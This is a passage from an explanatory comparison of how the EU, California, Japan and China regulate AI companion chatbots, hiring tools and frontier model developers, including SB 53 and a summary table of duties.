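- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot
- limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious
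- undergo independent child safety audits

Only a parent can change the time limits. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law's text lets an operator in that case connect the child directly to a crisis line instead.

Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027, but the same law repeals the older duties to users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old protections appear to end six months before their replacements begin.

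California's definition may also cover more products than China's. It includes chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but excludes those used only for purposes like customer service. A general chatbot based on B could qualify, since people use it for both work and company. Lecher reports that lawmakers named the 2026 law after a Californian teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, which is a general chatbot. China's rules exempt work assistants, so they might not cover the same product if it didn't offer emotional companionship.

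Which rules apply also depends on where the users are. The December 2025 draft of China's rules excluded products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* California's laws apply to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. A Chinese company that offered its app only to Californians would probably have to follow California's companion rules but not China's.

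The EU has no separate category for companion apps. Because the app is a chatbot, it must tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has been binding since August 2026. The start-up would break the EU's prohibitions if the app exploited a child's age in a way likely to cause significant harm. The app would be high-risk if it recognised emotions from users' faces or voices, but not merely because people become attached to it.

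In Japan, only general laws, such as consumer protection and privacy law, bind the start-up. The voluntary guidelines for business advise against manipulating people's decisions or emotions, which is relevant to an app that begs users not to leave.

### Why SB 53 reaches neither application

SB 53 doesn't apply to the recruitment tool or the companion, because it regulates companies that train frontier models. The start-up didn't train B, and fine-tuning B for either product probably wouldn't make the start-up a frontier developer, since the definition depends on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use.

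B's developer does have duties under SB 53, but they concern catastrophic risk, which doesn't include unfair rejections. A companion that contributed to one user's death would also fall far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

If the start-up built both products on Model A, the results for the applications would not change in any of the four places. The rules apply to these products because they rank applicants or keep someone company, which a much smaller model could also do.

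### The four systems compared

| Jurisdiction | What it sorts | Criterion | Main duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI systems | Purpose, such as hiring; some practices are banned | Manage risks, test, allow human oversight | Binding; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |
| EU | General-purpose models | Generality; for the higher tier, capability, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model; in the higher tier, also evaluate it, reduce risks and report incidents | Binding, with fines based on turnover |
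| California | Frontier developers | Training compute above 10²⁶; revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and reports; report incidents | Binding; up to $1 million per violation |
| California | Companion chatbots and automated employment decisions | What the product does | Protect users; avoid discrimination; give notice of some decisions | Binding; several duties start in 2027 |
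| Japan | AI businesses | Role as developer, provider or user | Assess and manage their own risks | Voluntary |
| Japan | The most advanced AI systems | Capability, with no threshold | Test, report and secure the systems | Voluntary; a proposed bill would add binding duties for high-performance AI |
| Japan | The government's generative AI projects | Task, users and human checking | Report high-risk projects to an advisory board | Binding on ministries |
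| China | AI services | Function and availability to the public | File certain services; control and label content; protect companion users | Binding; a recommended standard supplies the main tests |
| China | AI applications | Scenario, task, intelligence, and the likelihood and severity of harm | Assign one of five risk levels | Draft, with no added duties at higher levels |

B's developer could have avoided SB 53 by stopping training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, though its duties in China would have stayed the same. It could avoid filing in China by keeping the model in-house, but SB 53 would still apply. Either choice could leave it with a very capable model that one of the two governments had no duty to examine and knew little about.

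California and China differ most in how they regulate models, but their rules for AI companions are similar. Both have detailed rules for these products that address dependence, suicide and risks to children. California therefore regulates products one at a time, much as China does, in addition to regulating frontier developers under a separate law, SB 53.

The EU and China currently treat the recruitment tool more similarly than the table suggests. The EU's high-risk duties haven't started, so applicants in both places rely largely on general privacy law and its limits on automated decisions. From December 2027, the provider will have to show that the tool meets detailed requirements before selling it in the EU, while China has no equivalent check for hiring software.
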